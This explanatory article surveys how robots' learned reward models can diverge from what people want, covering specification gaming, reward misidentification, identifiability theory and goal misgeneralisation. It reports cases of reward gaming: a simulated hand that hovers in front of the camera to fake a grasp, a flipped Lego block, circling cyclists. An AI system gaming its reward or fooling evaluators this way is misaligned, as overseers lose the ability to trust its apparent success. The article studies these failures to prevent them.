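# Do learned reward models capture what people want from robots, and how can the gap be tested?

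## What is a learned reward model, and when does it capture what a person wants?

A learned reward model is a function that scores a robot's behaviour and that engineers fit to data instead of writing by hand. The data may be demonstrations, labelled outcomes or a person's choices between two attempts. The model is used in reinforcement learning, where a robot improves by trial and error, doing more of whatever earns a higher score. Because the model provides the scores, a person does not have to watch and grade every attempt. Whether the robot does what that person wanted depends on how well the scores match the person's judgement, including for behaviour nobody had seen when the engineers fitted the model.

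### The vocabulary, in one task

*Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) studies robot reward models using tasks such as "Pour the nuts from the red cup onto the plate". At each moment during the task, the robot receives an observation, typically one camera image from beside the table and one from its wrist. A policy, usually a neural network, turns observations into actions, such as a small movement of the arm or a change in the grip. A rollout is one recorded attempt at the task from start to finish.

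A reward is a number attached to each step of the rollout, and the return is the sum of those numbers. Often later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, states the aim of reinforcement learning as maximizing the expected value of this sum over the rollouts that the policy produces. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise that value and has no other information about the goal.

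Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 at the step when nuts reach the plate and 0 at every other step, with γ = 0.99. A pour that succeeds at step 50 has a return of about 0.61, and one that succeeds at step 100 has a return of about 0.37. Training will favour the faster pour even if it scatters a handful of nuts across the table, because the reward does not depend on spills.

Tian and colleagues use "reward model" to mean a model that takes a sequence of observations and an instruction, and returns a number for each time step. It can be used either to train a policy or to choose actions for a fixed one. In the second case, the policy proposes several actions, the reward model scores the expected outcome of each, and the robot carries out the best one.

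### Why a hand-written reward leaves things out

For a long time engineers wrote the reward themselves, and many still do, but each new task needs a new formula. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, reports that the formula typically combines the distance to a target with a condition for success, such as the bowl resting on the plate and the gripper being open.

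Besides taking labour to write, a formula covers only what its author thought of, and people rarely think of everything they take for granted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. Anyone who has watched the flip can see that the formula should also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the blue block.

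Household tasks have many conditions like these. Someone who asks a robot to lift a lid doesn't want it to hit the bowl, and someone who asks for a folded napkin doesn't want it torn. The specification problem is the difficulty of stating a goal so that behaviour that scores well is also behaviour the person wants. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explained why patching the reward formula doesn't solve this problem. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. A reward for one aspect of the room gives no weight to the others, so the robot can score higher by doing serious damage to save even a little time. The paper also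 considered a general penalty on any change to the surroundings. In its crude form this fails too, because a robot trained on it would resist changes that other people make.

Even a condition the designer remembers has to be measurable. In simulation, a program can read the position of every nut, but in a kitchen, as *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, the robot has to get the reward from its own sensor readings. The consequence, Gao and colleagues write, is that "unmeasured conditions remain unprotected". A robot can compute its distance to a cup from the cup's estimated position, but it needs other evidence to tell whether the cup is clean. Earlier projects solved this with extra equipment. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists thermal cameras for tracking fluids and accelerometers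 for detecting whether a door had opened. Each new task might require another device.

Better sensors would help, but Tian and colleagues doubt that they would be enough. People can judge the rollouts in their study accurately without force or touch data, so much of what matters is visible, and the hard part is turning it into a score.

### Learning the reward from people

Krakovna and colleagues observe that judging whether an outcome has been achieved is often easier than specifying it in advance. Learned rewards rely on this difference. A person supplies examples or judgments, and an algorithm looks for a function that fits them.

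**Demonstrations.** A person guides the robot through the pour several times. Imitation learning would copy the movements. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour earns a high return, then trains a policy on it. That reward can also score movements the person never made. Singh and colleagues note that demonstrators often have to push the arm by hand or steer it remotely, which few people find natural, and that showing the robot how to do a task defeats much of the purpose of letting it learn by trial and error. Some robots, such as those with many joints and a non-human shape, are also very hard for a person to steer.

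**Success labels.** A person only marks outcomes as success or failure, and a classifier learns to do the same. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) typically collected 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples per task, which took about five minutes. The classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate on evaluation data. The robot earned a positive reward when the classifier labeled the task complete and nothing otherwise, apart from a small hand-written penalty for needless gripper movements. Training on real robots, which also used demonstrations and human corrections, took between one and two and a half hours per task. The trained policy succeeded every time at inserting a memory card into a computer motherboard, compared with 29% for an imitation baseline. So a narrow learned reward can work very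 well, at least when a person is there to correct the robot during training.

The 95% figure may not hold once a policy is trained against the classifier, because the policy does not draw its situations at random from the evaluation data. Singh and colleagues describe what happens with a naively trained classifier: the policy reaches states unlike any in the training set, the classifier wrongly scores some of them as successes, and learning then steers the robot towards those states. Luo and colleagues collected more examples where they needed to correct such errors, while Singh and colleagues built the correction into training. At fixed intervals, their system picked the unlabelled image with the highest predicted probability of success and asked the user whether it really was one. They had first tried the standard method of asking about the images on which the classifier was most uncertain,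 but it worked poorly. The errors a policy exploits are false successes, so they are found among the high-scoring images. Between 25 and 75 such questions per run were enough for a real robot to learn to drape cloth, shelve books and push mugs onto a coaster within one to four hours.

In a **comparison**, the person watches two short clips and picks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this practical for neural networks. It used clips of one to two seconds, and chose comparisons over numerical grades because people found comparisons much easier to give consistently. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy produced new behaviour while training on a reward network's output, people compared clips of that behaviour, and the reward network was refitted to all the comparisons so far.

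To get from choices to scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers rollout B to rollout A as

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the returns that the reward model assigns to the two. Say A is a pour that spills and B is a clean one, and the model currently gives them returns of 1 and 2. Then exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39, and the predicted chance that the person picks B is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. If the person does pick B, fitting pushes the two returns further apart. At returns of 1 and 4 the predicted chance is about 95%.

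The result depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 101 and 102 also give 73%. A return of 2 therefore means better than a return of 1, not good in any absolute sense. The formula also assumes that people often make mistakes when two rollouts have similar returns and almost never when the returns are far apart. Christiano and colleagues thought this underestimated their raters' errors, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. With that allowance, the 73% becomes about 71%, and the prediction never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in returns.

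The method needed little human effort. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a reward the team spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

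### The hand that only appeared to grasp

The same post describes an early failure with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Human evaluators judged its attempts on video, and the policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. OpenAI addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

The evaluators preferred clips that looked like a grasp, so a reward model that scored such clips highly was predicting their preferences correctly. The error came from inferring what the robot had done from how it looked on camera, and more comparisons from the same camera angle would have repeated it. OpenAI reported the case as an anecdote, without a rate, so it is evidence that this error can happen but not of how often it does.

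Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) later worked out the theory in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. If people see everything and choose in line with the Bradley-Terry formula, enough comparisons fix the return of every rollout up to a constant, which is enough to determine the best policy. If people see only part of the scene, they choose according to what they believe happened, and the learned return becomes the return that a rollout *appears* to have. An invented example shows how this could favour the hovering hand. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0, and evaluators who see the hand and object overlap are 80% confident that the hand is holding the object. A policy that tries to grasp the object, and visibly fails half the time, has a true average return of 0.5 and an apparent average of 0.4. A policy that always hovers in front of the object has a true average of 0 and an apparent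 average of 0.8. Training on the apparent return therefore selects hovering, without requiring any intention to deceive.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version for the case where each state of the world always produces the same picture. If the policy that looks best is worse than the truly best one, it makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices some real performance to make a good impression, or does both.

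### Three things "capture" can mean

Someone who says that a reward model captures what people want may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own test.

The most modest claim is that the model predicts people's judgements of familiar behaviour. Researchers test this by holding back some of the labelled rollouts or comparisons during fitting and checking how often the model agrees with them. The classifiers in Luo and colleagues' work reached 95% accuracy on this kind of test. Such tests take little effort and need no robot training, but even a model with a perfect score is only as good as the judgements behind it, which were wrong in the grasping case.

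A stronger claim is that the model correctly ranks the behaviour of the policy it will train. That behaviour changes during training. Early rollouts may contain dropped cups and missed grasps, while later ones may contain two nearly clean pours that differ by a few nuts, or an odd manoeuvre that appears nowhere in the original data. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the result in the video game Pong was sometimes a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. They concluded that human feedback has to continue while the policy learns. To test the stronger claim, researchers can have people rank rollouts from the later policy and compare that ranking with the model's. Tian and colleagues ran a related check on stored rollouts from a range of robot policies and found that current models often give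 high scores to behaviour that people reject.

What matters most to the person using the robot is whether optimising the reward produces the behaviour they want. The only direct test is to train a policy on the reward and evaluate it with something other than the reward model: people's judgements, a physical measurement or, in simulation, a known function that stands for the intended reward. Gao and colleagues warn that a reward model that is accurate on existing records may be unreliable once optimisation drives the policy into new states. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulated feeding task in which a learned reward correctly predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons, yet the policy trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, against 99% for one trained on the true reward.

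Good behaviour after training does not prove that the learned reward is accurate either. Liang and colleagues note that a policy's performance depends on the reward model, the learning algorithm and the control system, and the robots in Luo and colleagues' experiments also had demonstrations and a human ready to take over. On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues' policies trained with 1,400 simulated comparisons even did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to success.

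How accurate the model has to be depends on what it is for. It can pick the best of five recorded pours if it ranks those five correctly. Training a policy requires it to stay accurate over thousands of attempts, while the learning algorithm keeps steering the robot towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour the model scores highly by mistake.

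## How can a reward fit its examples and still teach the wrong behaviour?

Many reward functions fit any given set of examples. Some of them lead to the same behaviour, so it does not matter which one the fitting procedure produces. Others agree on all the examples but give opposite scores to something the robot has not done yet. A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if enough of that data would leave only one candidate. Reward functions are rarely identifiable, so in practice it matters whether the remaining candidates would all train the same behaviour.

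### Differences that do no harm

Doubling every reward changes no decision, and neither does multiplying by any other positive number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a less obvious harmless change. They were studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra reward along the way so that a policy learns faster. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as how close the cup is to the plate. Whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′, add

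γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Over a rollout nearly all of these additions cancel, because each potential enters once with a plus sign and then, one step later, with a minus sign. If the potential at the end of the task is zero, the total addition is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The policy doesn't choose where it starts, so the addition cannot change which policy is best.

Shaping that lacks this form can teach the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the result, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so riding back and forth for ever earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 at each position, moving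 back also loses those 3 points, and each cycle loses 2 overall. The lecture quotes a real case from 1998, in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalised for driving away, and rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Even a constant bonus can change which behaviour earns the most. If the nut-pouring robot gets a reward of 1 on success, with γ = 0.99, and a bonus of 0.1 at every step until the task ends, never finishing is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. That is more than twice what the robot earns by succeeding at step 50.

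Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than scaling and potential-based shaping may make a worse policy look best. So reward models that score the same video very differently can still train the same policy, and a difference in only a few places can be enough to train opposite policies.

### What unlimited examples would leave open

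In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of a reward can be determined from several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply. They consider the ambiguity in a data source harmless if all the rewards that would have produced the same data also have the same best policies.

Comparisons do well by this standard. If people compare every possible snippet of behaviour, and make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, their answers determine the reward of everything that can happen. If they compare only complete rollouts, their answers don't determine a potential-based term that is the same for all starting states, or the rewards in situations the robot can never reach, but neither affects the best policy.

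A reward model would learn less from people who never made mistakes when comparing results. Suppose a robot can pour slowly, with a decent result every time, or quickly, with a perfect result (worth 1) 60% of the time and a spill (worth 0) otherwise. If the decent result is worth 0.5, the robot should pour quickly, and if it is worth 0.7, slowly. Flawless comparisons would show only that perfect beats decent and decent beats a spill, which is true in both cases. If people do make mistakes, and make more of them on close calls, their error rate shows how far apart two results are in value.

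Demonstrations constrain the reward less, because an expert's rollouts contain few of the states that the expert avoids. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in those states can take almost any value, as long as it doesn't make leaving the expert's path worthwhile. More demonstrations by the same expert would not change this.

A learned reward can also fit the demonstrations but fail when the environment changes. Researchers often model a demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational, meaning the person usually picks the better action and errs less often when the error would lose more reward. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping and by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average.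 For example, if sliding a tray leaves a cup standing half the time and topples it half the time, a reward of +1 for standing and −1 for toppling averages 0, and so does the reverse, so the demonstrations fit both. On a rougher table where the cup topples 90% of the time, sliding is worth −0.8 on average under the intended reward and +0.8 under the reversed one. The paper proves more generally that wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, a reward learned from such data could assign that action any average value.

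Varied data can rule out rewards that fit the examples but teach the wrong behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes the demonstrator's choices include a known kind of randomness.

In theory, then, comparisons are good enough to train a policy. But the proofs assume infinite data that covers everything possible, from people whose errors follow a formula. A robotics team has perhaps a few thousand rollouts, most of them roughly sensible attempts at the task. Skalse and colleagues list both finite data and inaccurate models of people as limits of their analysis.

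### A spoon behind the head

Narrow data can teach a feeding robot the wrong reward. The person wants the spoon at their mouth, so a natural reward is minus the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Another candidate is minus the spoon's signed distance from the mouth, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it.

| Spoon position | Minus distance | Minus signed position |
|---|---|---|
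| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 5 cm behind, at the back of the head | −5 | +5 |

If every recorded spoon approaches from the front, the two candidate rewards score each recording identically and so agree on every comparison. More recordings from the front would not distinguish them. A single comparison between a spoon at the mouth and one behind the head would distinguish them, but a sensible feeding attempt never puts the spoon behind the head. A policy trained on the signed version would still get a higher reward the further back it moves the spoon.

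Tien and colleagues found that a learned reward can do well on held-out comparisons even though optimising it produces behaviour that is poor under the intended reward. They called this reward misidentification. Their study was the first to examine such failures in preference learning systematically, as earlier work had mostly reported anecdotes.

The main evidence comes from three of the simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring food to a person's mouth on a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. Each task had a known reward function, which stood in for human preferences. The team trained an expert policy on that function, then recorded the expert while replacing some of its actions with random ones, at rates from 0 to 100%. This gave rollouts ranging from expert to random. The team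 paired 324 rollouts in every possible way, which produced 52,326 comparisons, and used the known function to label the better rollout in each pair.

A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and a new policy was then trained on that reward for a million steps. The test set contained 1,770 comparisons between 60 other rollouts. The conditions favoured reward learning because the labels had no errors and the network received all the information it needed to work out the true reward.

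| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success rate, policy trained on the learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate, policy trained on the true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Learned return of the policy trained on the learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return of the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

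All three learned rewards passed the obvious checks but still taught the wrong behaviour. The Reacher arm folded up and spun, the feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head, and the scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. The Reacher reward correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it scored a folded, spinning arm above both.

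A low success rate alone would not prove that the reward was at fault, because the learning algorithm might have failed to find good behaviour. The last two rows of the table rule that out. In all three tasks, the poor policy had a higher learned return than the successful one. If the algorithm had been the problem, the successful policy would have had the higher return. Since the algorithm did find behaviour with a high learned return, a better algorithm might have found even worse behaviour.

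The same check also identifies the opposite case, where a policy fails because of the learning algorithm rather than the reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the policy trained on a reward learned from the largest dataset did badly, but its return under that learned reward was only 191, against 816 for the policy trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues attribute the sounder reward to the simplicity of the task, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input.

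Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0 to about 1% in Itch Scratching. Test accuracy rose in all three tasks. The extra comparisons came from the same process as the earlier ones, so they mostly added detail about behaviour the dataset already contained.

### What makes misidentification more likely

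Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs, the network and the labels. In Reacher, the most damaging inputs were distractor features, which are measurements that play no part in the true reward. The true reward depends on the distance to the target and on effort, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. High speed went with high reward slightly more often than not in the data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Saliency maps, which show how strongly each input affects the score, revealed this.

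Such a weight can have little effect on the recorded data but dominate the reward during training. Suppose it adds 0.02 to the reward per unit of speed. If recorded speeds stay below 5, it never adds more than 0.1 per step and rarely changes a comparison, but an arm that spins at a speed of 100 gains 2 per step. In Reacher, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors the team removed. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the main error involved a feature that does matter, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Knowing which measurements are relevant therefore solves only part of the problem, because the network can still combine them in the wrong way.

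Larger networks did not reliably help either. Results improved steadily with network size only for Feeding with the largest dataset. In one case, the extra capacity went into matching the dataset. Measured by EPIC distance, which is how far apart two reward functions are, the larger network was closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the comparison data, but further from it on the states that the policy visited during training.

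A simulated rater whose mistakes followed the Bradley-Terry model mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, yet policy performance fell sharply while test accuracy stayed high. Some rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse policies than rewards with 98.5%, so choosing between them by validation accuracy would have selected the wrong one.

Missing information had the largest effect in Feeding. With the food hidden from the reward network, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and it succeeded 4% of the time. With the food visible to the network, the success rate in this comparison was 97.3%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. The robot could therefore feed someone without tracking the food, but the reward model needed that information to distinguish a good delivery from an empty spoon. Adding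 cameras or sensors for the policy would not have fixed the problem unless the reward model also received their output.

On the Itch Scratching task, more data, a larger network, removing distractors, perfect labels and full information had all failed to solve the problem. A successful scratch requires contact close to the target, movement since the last contact, and limited force. The network received the raw numbers for all of these but did not learn to combine them. Its performance rose sharply once it also received a signal for whether a scratch had taken place. But someone has to define a scratch to provide that signal, and one reason to learn a reward is to avoid writing such definitions.

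Tien and colleagues tried two repairs, and both failed. First, they trained a second network to recognise behaviour unlike the comparison data and subtracted a penalty for it during training. Results got worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty network as well. Second, they recorded ten rollouts from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the earlier ones, refitted the reward, and repeated this 50 times. Test error stayed low, but success stayed poor. This fits poorly with the work of Christiano and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues, whose robots depended on feedback collected during training. But Tien and colleagues describe their attempt as preliminary, and Singh and colleagues had asked specifically about the images with the highest scores. Still, the result shows that collecting new labels is not enough by itself.

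The experiment was run in simulation, using measurements instead of camera images as inputs and a formula in place of people. The recorded failures all came from disturbing an expert with random actions, and real robots fail in other ways. The experiment shows that high accuracy and bad behaviour can coexist under favourable conditions, but not how often they do in practice.

### What low error guarantees

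A small enough error on the data can guarantee good behaviour if the data cover what the policies do. The guarantee is a bound on regret, the amount of intended reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one.

Let J(π) be the average intended return of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) its average learned return. Let π* be the best policy under the intended reward and π̂ the best under the learned one. Then

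regret = J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, since no policy has a higher learned return than π̂. The outer brackets are the errors of the learned return on the rollouts of the two policies. Suppose that the learned return is off by ε on average over the dataset, and that neither policy produces any kind of rollout more than C times as often as it occurs there. Each outer bracket is then at most Cε, so

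regret ≤ 2Cε

With ε = 0.002 and C = 10, the regret is at most 0.04. With C = 1,000, the bound is 4, which guarantees nothing if intended returns lie between 0 and 1. If a policy produces something the dataset lacks, no finite C exists.

A feeding dataset illustrates the second case. Of every 1,000 rollouts, 999 approach from the front and one ends behind the head. The learned return equals the intended return for all 999, and the best of them scores 1. The remaining rollout has an intended return of 0 but a learned return of 2. The average error is therefore only 2 / 1,000 = 0.002, yet a policy that maximises the learned return goes behind the head every time and gets an intended return of 0 instead of 1.

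For a fixed dataset that contains every kind of rollout, reducing the error towards zero eventually brings the regret to zero. But no single error level is safe for all datasets, because the misjudged rollout could be one among a million. A test score of 99% means little without some idea of how the remaining 1% relates to what the policy will do. The calculation also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest learned return. Real training stops short of that, which may help or hurt.

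Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that more comparisons need not fix a reward that teaches the wrong behaviour. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. With n comparisons, the usual fitting method then estimates the weights with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But this error covers only the feature differences that appeared in the comparisons, weighted by how often each appeared. The paper also proves that in some problems, the policy chosen using the fitted reward earns on average at least 0.1 less true reward than the best policy, however large n is.

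In an invented example, people compare a robot's pours A and B ten thousand times, and A is better. A third pour, C, is compared only once, with A. C's true reward is 1 lower than A's, but under the Bradley-Terry formula a person still has a 27% chance of picking C. If they do, the reward model that best fits the data ranks C above A, and the robot chooses C from then on. The expected loss in reward is 0.27, and another million comparisons between A and B would not change that.

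Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated reward of anything the data barely cover before choosing. They prove that the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the dataset has suitable coverage. In the example, C would lose its advantage, which rests on one answer. The failed penalty in Tien and colleagues' experiment had a similar aim, but pessimism depends on a good estimate of what the data cover. The proof measures coverage with features that are fixed and known in advance, whereas the experiment used another neural network, which had exploitable errors of its own.

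Comparing attempts made in the same situation can also keep a model from learning irrelevant features of that situation. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards made of two parts, one that depends on the action and one that depends only on the situation. A rater might give higher grades to every attempt in a well-lit kitchen. Fitting a model to the difference between two grades from the same kitchen cancels the effect of the light, while fitting it to the grades themselves may not. But for linear models, Lee and colleagues find that using differences can be noisier, so neither method is always better. Their theory covers a single choice per situation, not the long sequences of actions that robots need. Comparison also cancels only influences that are equal for both attempts. It doesn't remove the influence of an arm's speed or the colour of the object it picks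 up, which vary from one attempt to the next.

### When nobody can add the missing comparison

Offline preference learning uses only rollouts recorded before training starts, so no new ones can be collected to resolve ambiguities. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark of six small grid worlds for this setting. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal cell, and the water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. In recordings of agents that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success very well. But a reward based on calm water would also give a high reward to an agent that stands still anywhere. In the other three worlds, the goal has a typical position or colour in 90% of the training cases, but this pattern is absent at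 test time.

The team trained each method five times with different random starting points. In a world with a strip of lava to cross, ordinary preference learning earned an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. The spread is more informative than the average because some runs learned the intended reward and others learned the spurious one. The data fit both rewards, so chance in the fitting process determined which one a run learned. A team that trains one reward model and sees it work therefore can't assume that another run on the same data would work too.

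Chen and colleagues' remedy is to choose more carefully which stored rollouts a person judges. They keep the judged rollouts in a sorted list and pick the next one according to how much knowing its place in the list would reduce uncertainty about the reward. The person then answers questions until that place is clear, so each insertion yields a comparison with every rollout already on the list. In the lava world, the average return rose to 17.7 and the standard deviation fell to 2.0. However, they describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and all the methods did poorly in a task of walking to a particular door. Sorting also depends on reliable answers, and the experiments included little noise.

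Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this problem on a simulated robot arm. The arm has to handle the larger of two cubes, and in the training comparisons for any one task the larger cube always has the same colour, so size and colour explain the answers equally well. The test swaps the colours. With camera images as input, the accuracy of standard reward models fell from 83% to 17% for picking and from 100% to 5% for pulling. Guessing would score about 50%, so these models had learned to follow colour. But with numerical measurements instead of images, accuracy for pushing dropped only from 100% to 99%.

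The method asks people to give a reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents rollouts. The method splits each representation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it, then requires the first part to explain the choice. One version also pushes the other part to contribute equally to both rollouts. When the reward model was trained on two tasks together, this raised its accuracy on image-based picking after the colour swap from 17% to 71%.

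Training on four tasks at once raised the score of the model given reasons to 96%, but part of that gain came from the variety of tasks. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so colour no longer explained all the answers. The same four-task training raised a standard model, which was given no reasons, from 17% to 53%. A program generated all the preferences and reasons, and people may give wrong reasons or vaguer ones, such as "it looks right", which would give the model no information about size.

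A learned reward can also work for the policy it was trained with but fail when reused to train another. McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that most studies judge a learned reward only by the policy trained alongside it. When they used finished reward models to train new policies from scratch, they found that this can fail, which they call a relearning failure. One plausible reason is that feedback during the original training corrected the reward's errors in situations the original policy encountered, but a new policy encounters different ones. One robot's success is therefore weak evidence that its reward model would work for training another.

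### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

A correct reward can also produce the wrong behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, the policy earns its reward during training by achieving the intended goal, but learns to pursue something else that coincided with it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and everything else 0, both during training and afterwards. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

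A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent remains competent while pursuing the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, examined an existing agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert that already knew the order. Turning the agent's view upside down left it stuck in one place, which is an ordinary loss of ability. When paired instead with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent competently followed the partner from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe the penalties and the reward function was correct throughout.

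As with the feeding robot, two explanations fit the training data and the agent learned the wrong one. But the agent received no reward for running past the coin, so the fault was in its policy rather than its reward function. The feeding robot's fault was in its learned reward, which was high when it moved the spoon behind the head. As Tien and colleagues note, both faults can occur together when the reward is learned. Even a perfect learned reward could train a policy that pursues the wrong goal in a new kitchen.

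The right repair depends on whether the reward is correct. In CoinRun it was, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, because the agent then missed out on reward when it ran past the coin. If the reward is misidentified, more varied training would give the policy more situations in which to earn reward for the wrong behaviour. Fixing a misidentified reward requires new judgements from people or better inputs to the reward model.

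Later work on goal misgeneralisation has looked for ways to find the useful training situations automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares maximising average reward with minimising the worst expected regret. Under the first objective, a policy loses little by failing in rare situations, so it can score close to the maximum while pursuing the wrong goal. The second objective prevents this, because a situation in which the wrong goal conflicts with the intended one counts in full, however rare it is. In grid-world experiments, methods that select training situations by regret were more robust than random variation, although they did not always find the policy the theory describes. They also need a reward that is correct in those rare situations, since they calculate regret from it.

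## How do current robot reward models turn a video and an instruction into a score?

Most current robot reward models start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text that can answer questions about pictures or video. A VLM already links words such as "nuts" and "plate" to what they look like, so one reward model can score many tasks from camera video and a written instruction. The training examples can still fit more than one reward, and the choice of labels strongly affects which one the model learns. For example, a model that predicts elapsed time and a model that predicts people's grades can both return 0.7 for the same video, but the two scores have different meanings.

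### What the number means

Liang and colleagues survey 114 methods and sort reward models into five families by the kind of information the model directly outputs. The table gives invented outputs for a robot that carried a cup of nuts halfway to a plate and then dropped it.

| Family | Question | Possible output after the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | Not done |
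| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | 0.1, down from 0.4 |
| Relative | Which is better? | The moment before the drop |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it at, and what can still be achieved? | 12 seconds to go, up from 6 |
| Hybrid | Several of these at once | Progress 0.1, not done, worse than another attempt |

These outputs can change differently after the drop. An outcome score can stay at "not done", since the task was unfinished before the drop as well. Some temporal value models estimate the robot's expected future return, which depends on the policy that will control it from then on. With the cup lying in the same place, the expected return may hardly change if that policy reliably picks up dropped cups, but it falls to almost nothing if the policy never recovers.

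### Scores from a VLM without reward training

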